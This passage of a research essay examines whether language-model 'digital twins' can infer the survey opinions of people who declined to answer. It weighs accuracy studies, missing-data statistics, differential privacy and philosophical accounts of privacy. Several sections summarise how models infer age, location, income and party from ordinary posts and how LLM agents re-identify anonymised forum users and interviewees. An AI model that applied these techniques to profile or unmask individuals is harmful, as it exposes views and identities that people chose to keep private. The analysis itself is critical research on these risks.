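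The profiles may have mattered too. Wang and colleagues used 15 fields, which did not include party or ideology. Pew compared its twins by party, and Wang and colleagues imply that Pew's prompts included it. Suchecki and Florès found that the attribute closest in meaning to the question tends to dominate a simulated answer. "Republican" is an obvious cue for almost any political question, and a model can easily exaggerate its influence. The models had little to go on when the label was "Catholic" and the question was about retirement income. On this account, a model exaggerates the differences that a label brings to mind and shrinks or distorts the others.

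Verasight found both errors in its own tests. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* reports an option that 43% of people and 100% of the simulated respondents chose. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the twins' answers within groups were closer to an even split than the real answers, and differed from the real figures by 10 to 14 points when broken down by party.

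The exaggerated version is the main concern for Joan. Her row holds a single answer, and her profile contains the word "Catholic". Few demographic labels are more closely related to abortion. Catholics disagree about abortion, but a model that relies on the most closely related label may give nearly all of them the same view.

### How much of the answer is about the person

A language model given only Joan's profile has no information about her beyond her group, and its picture of the group is imperfect. Adding a long record of her answers helps less than one might expect. In Peng and colleagues' studies, a record of more than 500 answers raised the share of variation explained from about 2% to about 4%. Interviews seem to help more, at least when they cover the same subjects as the questions.

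Ordinary statistical methods often predict people's answers better than language models do from the same information. In Suchecki and Florès's data, a statistical prediction from the profile explained 19% of the variation between individuals, while the language models' answers explained about 8% and 7%. Wang and colleagues' regression had its clearest advantage in estimates for groups and for the whole sample. With both the profile and earlier answers, it reproduced 82% of the group differences in the Pew survey, about twice the median language model's share. With the earlier answers alone, its estimates for the whole sample were off by about 2 points, compared with 22 to 51 points for the language models.

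*Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026) tests simulated answers on small samples from Korean surveys. Here too they gave worse estimates than the alternative, partial pooling, a standard method that steadies the estimate for a small group by drawing it towards the figures for everyone else. As the title indicates, partial pooling did not do better when the simulated answers were one input among others in a statistical model, so they may still carry some useful information.

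The comparison is not quite even, because a regression needs other people's real answers to the question. Joan's firm has those from the people who replied to its survey about abortion. For the most accurate guess about Joan, the firm would probably do better to fit a regression to that survey than to prompt a language model. The language model is more useful for a question that nobody has asked yet, where no regression is possible and the firm has no human answers to check against. Wang and colleagues expect that label-following may be worse there than in their tests, since a person's earlier answers may be less informative about a new subject and the model may rely more on the profile.

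## What can a model infer about people who declined or were never asked?

Most of the people a pollster approaches end up in Joan's position. For its August 2026 panel survey, Pew Research Center reports a cumulative response rate of 3%, although 92% of the panel members it invited took part. Pew had lost nearly everyone else earlier. For 1,000 adults whom Pew sets out to recruit, its published rates work out like this:

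| Stage | Share who continue | People left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the recruitment survey | 12% | 120 |
| Agree to join the panel | 74% | 89 |
| Are still active when the August survey starts | 40% | 36 |
| Answer the August survey | 92% | 33 |

About 880 of the missing 967 never answered the recruitment survey, so Pew has no answers from them. The rest gave Pew at least a few answers before they turned down the panel, dropped out of it or missed this survey.

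Even within Pew's panel, it is hard to tell who refused and who just didn't respond. In August, 436 invited members were missing from the results. Of these, 305 never logged on or came to the phone, 98 made contact but completed no questions, and 30 stopped partway. Pew removed the other three because of poor-quality answers. It classes the 98 and the 30 as refusals, but some of them may have meant to come back later.

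### What a pollster still knows about them

When a household ignores its letter, Pew has only an address, but the address can be linked to other information. Census statistics for the area give typical incomes, education levels and ethnic backgrounds, though these describe the neighbourhood as a whole and may be quite wrong for the person who received the letter. A voter file can add the names of registered voters at the address and the elections they voted in. Pew already matches its panel members to a national voter registry to confirm that they voted. Data companies also sell household details such as home ownership or estimated income, some of which are guesses.

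All of this is equally available for people whom the firm never invited, such as Joan's neighbour.

### How statisticians handle missing people and missing answers

Survey statisticians have dealt with nonresponse for decades, mostly without guessing what any particular person who declined thinks. When people are missing from a survey altogether, statisticians usually adjust for it by *weighting*, which counts some participants more than others. If people without degrees are 60% of adults but only 40% of participants, each participant without a degree counts one and a half times.

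Pew weights its panel by age, sex, education, race, religion and party, among other things. It also adjusts for how often people use the internet, whether they volunteer, and whether and how they voted in 2024. People who volunteer are probably also more willing to answer surveys. Weighting gives more influence to participants who resemble Joan, without adding anything to her record.

Statisticians use imputation to fill in answers to questions that participants skipped. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard approach, *multiple imputation*, which produces several completed copies of the data with different plausible values in the gaps. In one common version, each gap is filled with a real answer from one of several participants whose predicted answers are similar. A woman who skipped a question on abortion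 might be against legal abortion in three of five copies and for it in the other two. The copies differ deliberately, so that the analyst can see how uncertain the results are, and the differences also make it hard to mistake the answer in any one copy for her opinion.

Guesses that are too weak to say much about individuals can still improve an estimate for the whole population. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, predicted answers to 37 opinion questions from the General Social Survey for a Census Bureau file of about 3.4 million records. The file contains people's demographics but not their answers to those questions. Wei and Zhu then corrected the predictions with the survey's real answers:

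estimate = average prediction in the large file + average of (real answer − prediction) among survey participants

Suppose a model predicts that 66% of the people in the census file would say yes to some question. It predicts 65% for the survey's participants, but only 60% of them said yes. The second prediction is 5 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the census file is 61%.

If the predictions explain 10% of the variation between people, this method gives the precision of a survey about 11% larger. Across the opinion questions, statistical models trained on earlier surveys gave an average gain of 7.5%, and the best language model gave 2.8%. The method uses only the average of the predictions, so nobody has to store a person's prediction beside their name. But Wei and Zhu point out that it does not correct nonresponse bias. Its correction relies entirely on participants' answers,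 so it fails if the people who declined think differently.

### When the refusal depends on the answer

The central problem is whether people who decline think differently from those who take part. Statisticians distinguish three cases. Answers are *missing completely at random* if the reason they are missing is unrelated to the person, as when a computer fault wipes some of the records. They are *missing at random* if refusing depends only on things the pollster knows. For example, rural Catholic women might refuse more often, but those who refuse have the same mix of views as those who take part. Weighting and imputation can correct for this. Answers are *missing not at random* if refusing depends on the missing answer itself, even among people with the same profile. A woman who supports legal abortion in a strongly Catholic county may prefer not to discuss it with a stranger.

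*Missing at random* is a misleading name, since it allows very large differences in who refuses. The harder case, where whether an answer is missing is related to the answer itself, may also be the more common one. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research* (2026), which tests ways of filling gaps in a survey on disaster preparedness, describes this as typical of missing answers in real surveys.

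In an invented example, the firm invites 1,000 women with Joan's profile to a survey that asks whether public health insurance should cover abortion. A hundred take part, and 60 of them say yes. Among the 900 who decline, only 40%, or 360 women, would have said yes. A model that has learned from the participants' answers guesses yes for every decliner, because yes was the more common answer for this profile. It is right about 360 of the decliners and wrong about the other 540, or 60%. Tossing a coin for each woman would have got about 450 right.

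The firm would have no sign that anything was wrong. If it tested the model on participants' answers that it had held back, it would find the model right 60% of the time, but the model is right about only 40% of decliners. True support is 420 out of 1,000, or 42%. The firm would report 60% from its participants alone, and 96% if it added the 900 guesses to the file as though they were answers. Interviewing more women who were willing to take part wouldn't help, because it would only measure support among participants more precisely.

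If the firm knew about the 40%, it could treat refusal as evidence, guess no for every decliner, and be right 60% of the time. So a refusal can reveal something about a person's views, but only to someone who has information from outside the survey. Election results sometimes provide it, because they include the votes of people who avoid pollsters. A pollster can also offer decliners more money to take part, although those who then agree may differ from those who still refuse. No official record exists of what people think about abortion, so the firm cannot check its guesses about the women who never reply.

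Researchers can imitate missing answers by deleting ones they already have, as Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues did with 140 questions from Pew's panel. For each question, they took 500 people and removed half of the answers, in some runs mostly from one end of the scale. They then had language models and standard statistical methods fill the gaps.

When the deletion depended on the answer, every method that learned from the remaining answers reproduced their skew. A language model that saw no other participants' answers came closest to the true distribution, presumably because the skewed answers could not affect it. It was much worse at preserving the relationship between people's answers and their political ideology. Its 95% confidence intervals should have contained the true value about 95% of the time, but did so in only 68% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 88% for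 the main statistical method.

The best language-model set-up roughly matched the statistical methods but did not beat them. The statistical methods assume that decliners would have answered as similar participants did, while the language model relies on associations it learned in training. Holtdirk and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify either approach from the data when refusal depends on the answer a person would have given. They suggest using language models to explore how much a result would change if decliners differed from similar participants, which seems sensible because it presents the guesses as assumptions.

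### A skipped question in a long record

A panel member who answers hundreds of questions and refuses one is in a very different position from Joan. Kim and Lee removed answers from the General Social Survey and tested how well their model could restore them. The 2026 revision of their paper uses data covering 68,846 people and 3,699 questions, with all answers reduced to two options, such as agree and disagree.

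They measured accuracy with *AUC*, the chance that the model gave a higher probability of agreement to a randomly chosen response that agreed with a statement than to a randomly chosen one that disagreed. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| What was missing | AUC |
|---|---|
| Individual answers | 0.868 |
| A question's answers for a whole year | 0.862 |
| A question that nobody in the data had answered | 0.701 |

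As with the correlations in Park's study, much of these scores comes from knowing which statements are popular. When Kim and Lee shuffled the participants, so that the model used the wrong person's information, AUC in the missing-year test fell from 0.857 to 0.720, still well above the 0.5 expected by chance. The drop is a better guide than the original score to what the person's other answers contribute.

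That contribution is large enough to matter to someone who wants to keep one view private. A survey with only 50 questions was enough for an AUC of 0.83. It may not help much if the person skips the obviously related questions either. For the question on same-sex marriage, Kim and Lee removed the 50 most closely related questions from the training data, including those about homosexuality, and accuracy fell only slightly. They acknowledge that such a model may be able to estimate opinions that people "may have chosen not to answer".

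This test, like other accuracy tests, covers only answers that people gave. Kim and Lee also simulated refusals whose likelihood depended on the answer, and their model did better than the standard methods there too. But AUC measures ranking, so it can stay high even if the model overestimates agreement for every decliner by 20 points. Their simulation can't show how people who really refused would have answered.

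The estimates were much weaker for questions that nobody had answered. Only 17.5% of the estimated public totals were within 5 points of the real figure, compared with 91.9% when only individual answers were missing. The withheld questions also resembled others in the survey, so performance on an entirely new topic could be worse. GPT-4o did about as well on never-asked questions when its prompt included a person's demographics and answers to the ten most closely related questions, choosing the right one of two answers about 70% of the time.

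Kim and Lee's method can't produce anything for Joan, because it depends on a participant's own answers and she gave none. Refusals are easiest to fill in for people who have already told the pollster a great deal.

### Carrying answers over to other people

To infer anything about Joan, a model has to generalize from other people, and those who answer surveys may not be typical. In *Learning from Convenience Samples*, Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025) tested how well this kind of generalization works using votes in Germany's 2017 federal election. In separate experiments, they fine-tuned language models (trained them further on examples of the task) using only students, only people in the eastern state of Thuringia, or only the unemployed. They then had the models predict the votes of a random fifth of all the survey's participants.

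Models trained on data from students or Thuringians generally predicted individual votes better than standard statistical classifiers. They may have combined the few examples with information about German politics from their earlier training. The unemployed were only 2% of participants, and with so few examples, GPT-4o without extra training made the best predictions, though its lead was small.

None of the predictions was very reliable. The study scored them with *macro-F1*, which weights small and large parties equally and has a maximum of 1. Even the best models trained on these narrow groups often scored below 0.6.

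The predictions also used information that a pollster would rarely have about a decliner, including attitudes to immigration and party identification. Party identification was by far the best predictor of the vote, and removing it made the predictions worse. The researchers note that people who don't report their vote often don't report their party either, so the tests without it are more realistic. They recorded other missing answers, such as a refusal to state income, because the gap might itself be informative, but they left out everyone who had not reported a vote. The experiment shows that models can sometimes generalise from students to other participants, but it includes no real decliners.

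Official records offer another way to describe someone who won't answer questions. Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, added such records to the profiles of 1,500 members of Verasight's panel. The records showed whether each person had voted in a 2024 primary and in that year's general election, but not for whom. The researchers also told the model to reason step by step. Together, these changes did not measurably improve accuracy.

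Adding each person's real answer to a question about tariffs brought their simulated answers closer to their real ones but did not make the totals accurate. With all of this information, GPT-5 still missed the panel's result on immigration by 11.3 percentage points.

Verasight sells surveys, so a poor result for simulation suits it. The profiles also already included each person's party and ideology, which left turnout records with little to add. The same records might help more for a decliner whose party is unknown. In *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026), detailed information beyond demographics did significantly improve predictions, but the predictions were of people's incomes and how much money they would accept to give up certain goods. Extra information seems to help when it is relevant to the question, and whether someone voted reveals little about their views on immigration.

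### Inferring a profile from ordinary posts

People who never answer surveys may still write a great deal online. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gave the first broad demonstration that a general language model can infer personal traits from ordinary posts using only a prompt. Earlier researchers had inferred such traits from Facebook likes and browsing histories, but they had to train special-purpose models on many examples with known answers.

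"Beyond Memorization: Violating Privacy via Inference with Large Language Models" tested how well nine models could infer eight attributes, including age, sex, location, education and income, from 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users. The clues could be slight. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

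GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers and worked 240 times as fast. GPT-4 is now old, and the larger models in the study did better than the smaller ones, so current models can probably do at least as well.

GPT-4's score of 85.5% applies only to attributes that a careful human reader could find in the text. The researchers read the comments themselves to establish the correct answers, and kept only those of which they were reasonably sure. This left 1,066 of a possible 4,160 attributes (eight for each of 520 users), so about three-quarters had no answer to score. The researchers also chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details.

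The study tested the kinds of attributes that go into a persona prompt, though not political attitudes. A firm that knew only a decliner's online account could infer a profile from the posts and then simulate answers from that profile, but errors would accumulate. GPT-4 was right about sex 97.8% of the time, age 78.3%, education 67.8% and income 62.5%. If these errors were independent, GPT-4 would get all four right for about a third of people (0.978 × 0.783 × 0.678 × 0.625 ≈ 0.32), even when the posts contained clues to all of them.

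### Inferring politics from posts about other things

*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether models can infer political alignment. The test used arguments by 3,511 Debate.org members who had stated that they were Republicans or Democrats, and comments by 1,992 Reddit users who were active and well received in a conservative or a Democratic forum. It excluded comments from those two forums. GPT-4o and a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, had to choose between the two parties and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

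A single text revealed fairly little, but combining many texts revealed much more. For non-political posts on Reddit, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.606 on individual texts, where random guessing would score 0.5. Taking a majority vote of the model's most confident predictions for each user raised the score to 0.799. The score for political posts was 0.829, so avoiding politics gave these users little protection. On Debate.org, the score for non-political arguments was lower, at 0.685.

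Models could infer a person's party from their Debate.org arguments about religion almost as well as from their arguments about politics (0.742 against 0.750). Sports, music, fashion and films were less revealing, although mentions of Tesla or Taylor Swift made GPT-4o more confident. Some posts in general forums will have been political, but the models still did well when Lee and colleagues repeated the test after filtering out texts that might be explicitly political.

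These results probably overstate how well the models would do on someone like Joan. Every user in the study had either announced a party or taken part in a strongly partisan forum, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such people are more willing than average to signal their politics. People who keep their views to themselves may leave fewer clues. The models also chose between only two parties, in samples split almost evenly between them, so the scores don't measure how well they would do with independents or in countries with many parties.

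Even a correct guess about a person's party does not reliably reveal how they would answer a survey question. Suppose a model identifies people's parties correctly 80% of the time, and 75% of each party's supporters take their party's side on abortion. If the model always gives the usual position of the party it guessed, it will be right about a person's own view 65% of the time (0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25). Some of those answers will be right only by accident, because the model guessed the wrong party for someone who disagrees with their own.

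## How does an inferred answer differ from a leaked or re-identified one?

If Joan had answered the survey on abortion and a hacker had copied the file, the hacker would have the answer she gave. The firm's simulated answer might match it, but the firm would have guessed it from what it knew about women like her.

Survey researchers have mostly prepared for hackers who steal data. In *Data Privacy in the AI Era and Implications for Survey Practice*, Lin and Slavković informally distinguish privacy, a person's right to control who gets information about them, from confidentiality, releasing data without publicly identifying anyone. A promise of confidentiality covers the answers people give, so it doesn't protect someone who declined the survey and whose answers a model then inferred.

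The table compares her case with four more familiar privacy failures.

| | What someone learns | Whose data they need | Is it true? | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | The contents of a stored record | The person's own | As true as the record | Access controls and encryption before, notice after |
| Re-identification | Whose record an unnamed one is | The person's own, plus a source that names them | The record is real, but the match can be wrong | Removing details, or not releasing the file |
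| Memorised training text | A passage that the model trained on | Text about the person | Often an exact copy, but a predictable passage can look like one | Removing the text and retraining |
| Membership inference | Whether a record was in the training data | The record itself | Uncertain for a single record | Differential privacy |
| Simulated answer | What people with a given profile tend to say, attached to one person | The person's profile and other people's answers | Unknown for a decliner | Breaking the link to the person, or deleting the answer |

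### Failures that begin with a real record

Dwork (2011) observes in *The Promise of Differential Privacy* that people usually associate a loss of privacy with a loss of control over who can access information, where it goes or what others use it for. In a breach, control over access fails. Joan could complain about use, since the firm used a contact list to produce opinions, but nobody broke in and no answer of hers leaked.

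Re-identification starts with a real answer and searches for the person who gave it, while Joan's firm starts with an identifiable person and simulates an answer. Dwork's examples of re-identification include a Massachusetts governor's medical records, found in supposedly anonymous data, and Thelma Arnold's search history, found in records that the internet company AOL had released.

Language models have made such searches much cheaper. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. After the details that directly identified them were removed, an AI agent with web search tried to work out who they were. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. These users had never hidden their identities, so they were probably easier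 to find than people who do.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to re-identify scientists from interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published with some details redacted. Of the 24 interviews that discussed a publication, Li matched six to the specific work, for less than 50 cents per attempt. Some participants in the published interviews had criticised colleagues or doubted their own technical skills, and a correct match would attach their names to those remarks. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of the raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Researchers who build digital twins from long interviews hold transcripts much like these, so the people they interviewed face this older risk of re-identification regardless of how well the twins perform.

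A model can also repeat its training text. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises evidence that outsiders have extracted hundreds of passages word for word, some of them rare and sensitive. Larger models repeat more of their training text, and passages that appear in it many times are more likely to be repeated.

A model can produce a passage correctly without having memorised it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave a model the openings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced exactly the next ten tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). It did so for about 7.5% of passages from its training data and about 1.8% of similar passages outside that data, so roughly a quarter of the training passages that appeared memorised were predictable text.

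The same comparison could separate memory from inference in a survey simulation. If a model gets more answers right for people whose records it trained on than for similar people whose records it never saw, the difference suggests memory. This matters for the General Social Survey, whose individual records are public. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that three models, when asked to recall the survey's published 2022 results, replied every time that they did not recall them. The paper acknowledges that this test covers only the totals and doesn't rule out training on individual records. A correct simulated answer for someone in that survey could therefore be partly a leak. A correct answer for Joan can't be a leak unless she stated her view somewhere else that ended up in the training text.

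Membership inference reveals less, because whoever runs the test already has the record and only learns whether the model trained on it. That can still be sensitive, for example if all the training records came from people with a stigmatised illness. The test is also weak for a single record. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated part of a small open model's training with 7,814 documents added. They chose each document by coin toss from a closely matched pair and left the other out.

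They then compared this model with one whose training was otherwise identical, an advantage no real attacker would have. When they allowed false alarms for 1% of the unseen documents, their main test identified only 3.8% of the documents the model had seen once. But it identified most scientific papers once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times. Membership inference also works much better on fine-tuned models, according to *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), so source respondents face a greater risk from a model that a company has tuned on its own survey.

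The survey data did not include Joan, so the correct result of a membership test for her is negative, but the firm can still simulate her answers.

### What differential privacy promises

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect what an organisation publishes. The US Census Bureau adopted it for the 2020 census. Dwork defines it by comparing two databases, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains one extra person's record. K is the procedure that turns a database into a published result, with some randomness added, and S is any set of possible results. The procedure gives ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair of databases and every S,

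Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

Adding or removing one person's record can therefore change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, and a result with a 20% chance when Joan's record is absent has at most a 22% chance when it is present. If ε is 1, the chance could rise to 54%.

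A survey can meet the definition by adding random noise to the counts it publishes. Suppose that 10,000 women with Joan's profile answer a survey and 7,000 of them favour further restrictions on abortion. One woman can change that count by at most 1, and random noise with an average size of 10 is enough for an ε of 0.1. The survey might publish 7,012 instead of 7,000. That figure reveals almost nothing about how any particular woman answered, but anyone can still see that about 70% of the group favour restrictions.

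Differential privacy deliberately preserves statistical patterns in a population. Dwork explains why with the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would rise whether or not her data were in the study, so the harm comes from the finding and not from her participation. The finding also helps her by leading her to join a programme to quit smoking. Researchers could prevent every inference about Mary only if they learned nothing about smokers.

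An older standard would count that finding as a disclosure. Cormode (2010), in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, quotes the statistician Dalenius, who held that a disclosure occurs if a published statistic lets someone determine a person's value more accurately than before. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) objects to such before-and-after comparisons because they treat even general knowledge, such as the link between smoking and cancer, as a privacy violation.

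The two standards lead to opposite conclusions about Joan. Suppose the survey raises the firm's estimate of the chance that she favours restrictions from 50% to 70%. Dalenius would call that a disclosure if it made the firm's guess more accurate. Differential privacy instead compares the probability of the survey's results with and without her record. She has no record in the survey, so D and D′ are the same database, the two probabilities are equal, and the condition holds for her even when ε is zero. By this measure her refusal fully protected her, even though the firm still has a row that gives her answer as "illegal in most cases".

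Differential privacy in training protects only the data used to train the model. Joan's age, religion and place of residence enter later, in the persona prompt, and whoever runs the model can read them.

### Is a guess from population patterns a privacy attack?

Cormode showed that such guesses can be accurate even under differential privacy. In one test, a simple classifier learned from noisy counts of about 30,700 adults and then guessed people's marital status from attributes such as education, occupation and income. It was about equally accurate whether or not a person's records had been used to build it. For about a quarter of people, it gave a single marital status a probability above 80%, and in some tests its confident guesses were right 85% of the time. Cormode concludes that "an attack is in the eye of the beholder". Someone who feels sure of a woman's private information has no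 reason to care whether she contributed to the study.

In June 2021 *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, by ten researchers including Dwork, took the opposite position. It was a reply to Kenny and colleagues, who had predicted the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million North Carolina voters from their names and locations. The predictions were as accurate with the Census Bureau's new privacy protection as without it, so Kenny and colleagues concluded that the protection might be incomplete. The ten researchers saw the same result as proof that the protected data were still useful. They wrote that calling such a prediction a violation would be "to define science to be a privacy attack". In their view, the prediction reflects a statistical relationship between name, place and ethnicity and is not about the individual, since it changes when she moves across the country.

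This is a convincing defence of the Census Bureau, which published a pattern, but a less convincing one of an organisation that applies a pattern to a particular voter and keeps the result. The researchers say the prediction does not follow a woman from one neighbourhood to another. But if Joan moved to a city tomorrow, the simulated answer saved in her row would still be "illegal in most cases" until somebody ran a new prompt.

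Some of the disagreement is about what "privacy" should cover. *Differential Privacy and Machine Learning* (Ji, Lipton and Elkan, 2014) distinguishes individual privacy from *population privacy*, which a study might breach by disclosing that members of a certain family are prone to a genetic condition. It uses "privacy" only for the individual kind, on the grounds that people can't easily protect themselves against breaches of population privacy. This narrower definition makes the engineering problem manageable, but a person whose answers a model infers could give the same reason for including population privacy. *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Han and Wang) describes the exclusion as an assumption of differential privacy and investigates how much other people's records can reveal about one person's.

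In an *attribute inference attack*, someone who knows part of a person's record uses a model trained on the full records to work out a missing sensitive value. Earlier studies had treated successful guesses as evidence of leakage. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) helps distinguish leakage from inference by measuring how often an attacker could guess correctly by ordinary imputation, without the model.

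In one experiment, researchers trained a small neural network on 50,000 Texas hospital records, then looked for Hispanic patients among 10,000 of those patients. About 28% of patients were Hispanic. The attacker had some other patients' complete records to learn from, and chose the 100 people who seemed most likely to be Hispanic. The table shows how many of those 100 were Hispanic, on average.

| Method | 5,000 records to learn from | 500 records | 50 records |
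|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation without the model | 62 | 39 | 24 |
| Attack using the model's outputs | 60 | 42 | 33 |
| Attack using the model's internal workings | 64 | 51 | 50 |

With 5,000 records, the differences between the methods were within the margin of error. With 50, imputation did no better than choosing people at random, while an attacker who could inspect the model's internals was correct about twice as often. Even then, the attack was just as likely to succeed whether or not the patient's own record was in the training data. The attacker had learned from the model what was typical of Hispanic patients and applied that to individuals.

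On one view, a model leaks information only to the extent that its guesses are more accurate than imputation, so releasing it adds no risk if an attacker could make the same guess from public statistics. Jayaraman and Evans accept this when the patterns behind the guess are public, but they consider the model's extra accuracy a privacy concern when those patterns are not. They also present the counterargument that an inference harms someone just as much whether it came from her own record or from other people's.

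On the first view, how much a language model leaks about Joan depends on what other data the firm has. The firm can predict her answer on abortion by fitting a regression to other women's answers, so the model probably leaks little or nothing there. For a question the firm has never asked anyone, the model may supply patterns the firm lacked, and some of its accuracy then counts as leakage. Joan is equally exposed in both cases if the guesses are equally good.

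The baseline also moves. Once anyone can buy access to a capable model, whatever that model can infer becomes something an attacker could have known anyway, and the next model appears to leak less. (The hospital figures themselves don't carry over to language models. They come from small networks trained on a single table, and customers of a commercial model can't usually inspect its internal workings.)

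Comparing a model with imputation is a good way to test whether the model reveals more than its users already knew. It can't settle whether the firm may attach a guess to Joan, because that is a moral question that depends on whether the guess wrongs or harms her.

### Which repairs carry over

Deleting records from the training data does little to prevent inference. Jayaraman and Evans's attack confidently identified about 39 Hispanic patients, on average, whom imputation would have missed. When they removed those patients' records and retrained the network, about 23 of the 39 were still exposed, along with about 11 patients who had not been before. Training with differential privacy didn't help either. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that people can't prevent this kind of inference by withholding their data, which leaves limiting access to the model or what it discloses.

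Joan would benefit more from the deletion of her entry in the contact list, which supplies the profile, and of the simulated answer itself. These deletions may not last, because the firm can buy the list again and generate a new answer for about a cent. A leaked answer poses a different problem, because the organisation that lost it can't recall the copies.

Encryption can keep outsiders from reading a file, but Joan's firm holds the key. Dwork similarly argues that in data analysis generally, the analyst and the adversary are the same party, so a privacy goal modelled on encryption cannot work. The firm should still encrypt its simulated answers, because a hacker who stole unencrypted ones could link them to Joan through the contact list and might not realise that she never gave them.

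Anonymisation helps if it breaks the link between the answer and Joan. Removing names from the training data leaves the patterns in place, and if her name is removed from the prompt, the firm can still use her respondent number to identify her. The firm could keep only group totals, or it could destroy the respondent numbers and keep only broad profiles, since a detailed profile could still identify her. Lin and Slavković warn that this risk can grow after data are released, as others link them to new sources or use them in new models.

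An organisation sends a breach notice to tell people what it lost and when, so that they can protect themselves. When the firm simulates Joan's answer, it loses no data, and she has no reason to suspect anything. The firm could tell her that it has generated an answer, but it would have to contact someone who has already refused to take part. If the answer were wrong, she could correct it only by telling the firm what she had declined to say.

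## Does guessing a person's view wrong them, and what harm can follow?

In 2014 Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in the UK and Ireland, launched an app called Radar. It alerted users when it detected signs of distress in the public posts of anyone they followed on Twitter. Samaritans did not tell the people it monitored or ask for their consent, and it said privacy was not an issue because the posts were public. Within a couple of days, critics had started a petition in which they accused the charity of breaching people's privacy. Radar went offline within nine days of its launch and did not return.

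Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, use Radar to test theories of privacy. They leave open whether Samaritans violated anyone's rights, but think a theory should at least be able to explain how it could have. Like Joan's firm, Radar inferred something private from facts that were not secret, though Radar used people's own words and the firm has only a four-entry profile.

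The petition shows that people felt wronged, but it doesn't show that anyone was harmed. Either can happen without the other. A stranger who reads Joan's diary and never mentions it wrongs her without making her life worse. If an employer turns her down for a better candidate, that does make her life worse, but the employer hasn't wronged her.

### Private conclusions from facts that are not private

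The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1975 that people give up their right to privacy over a picture if they let others see it, even if they only left it lying about. Rumbold and Wilson point out that the same reasoning would cover anything a viewer can infer from the picture. They reject this reasoning because waiving a right is intentional, so a driver who absent-mindedly leaves her keys in the car still owns the car.

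Rumbold and Wilson's main example is Annabel, an actress who posts her DNA online to promote genetic research. She doesn't realise that an expert can tell from it that she has a rare disorder she wants to keep secret. A researcher works this out and tells the newspapers. Annabel meant to publish her DNA but not her diagnosis, so in their view the researcher has violated her right to privacy.

On this view, if Annabel chats to Sherlock Holmes at a party and he deduces her condition from her stories, he infringes her right just by trying to work it out, even if he tells nobody. Rumbold and Wilson accept this awkward consequence, but they limit the duty in several ways. People don't have to avoid conclusions they can't help drawing, but they do have to hold back when they have reason to think that a fact was private and that the person would want it to stay private. The right doesn't cover judgements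 of character, such as whether someone is wise or modest. It can also give way to other considerations, so Rumbold and Wilson would say that a detective who looks into a suspect's private life infringes the suspect's right but does not violate it.

None of the first three limits excuses Joan's firm. Her view on abortion is a fact about her that she can share or keep private, the firm can easily guess that she may want to keep it private, and it ran the persona prompt deliberately. The firm would have to argue that its research is important enough to override her right.

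Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends an opposing rule called the Inference Principle. Under this rule, anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. Suppose that Jones often tells his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data and finds that owners of such trucks are very likely to vote Republican. Jones wants to keep his politics to himself, but he chose to talk about the truck, and Tim obtained the data legitimately. Since every step was legitimate, Mainz can't see how inferring Jones's politics could violate his right to privacy.

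Mainz also argues that Rumbold and Wilson ask too much of people. If Tim already knows about the correlation and knows he can't stop himself drawing the conclusion, he would have to look away when Jones drives home, or put his fingers in his ears when Jones mentions the truck. This is a good objection to restricting what people think, but a much weaker one to restricting a company, which can avoid the inference by not running the prompt.

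The Inference Principle may not help Joan's firm anyway, because it covers only information obtained legitimately. If Joan told her parish that she is Catholic and somebody sold that fact to a pollster, the principle doesn't settle whether the pollster may draw conclusions from it. Mainz is willing to concede that companies and governments have obtained much of their personal information illegitimately. Mainz also suggests that it can be deceptive to ask for harmless-looking facts knowing they will reveal what the other person wants to hide. That would apply to a survey company that asked its panel 50 innocuous questions to work out the one answer that members refuse to give.

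### Must the guess be true, well founded or acted on?

Annabel does have the disorder and Jones does vote Republican, whereas a simulated answer may be false, and even a good one is only probable. Munch's dissertation on the morality of privacy, *Don't Look* (2021), considers inferences like this: most people with Joan's profile favour further restrictions on abortion, and Joan has that profile, so she probably favours them too. The conclusion remains only probable, however much data the firm collects about the group.

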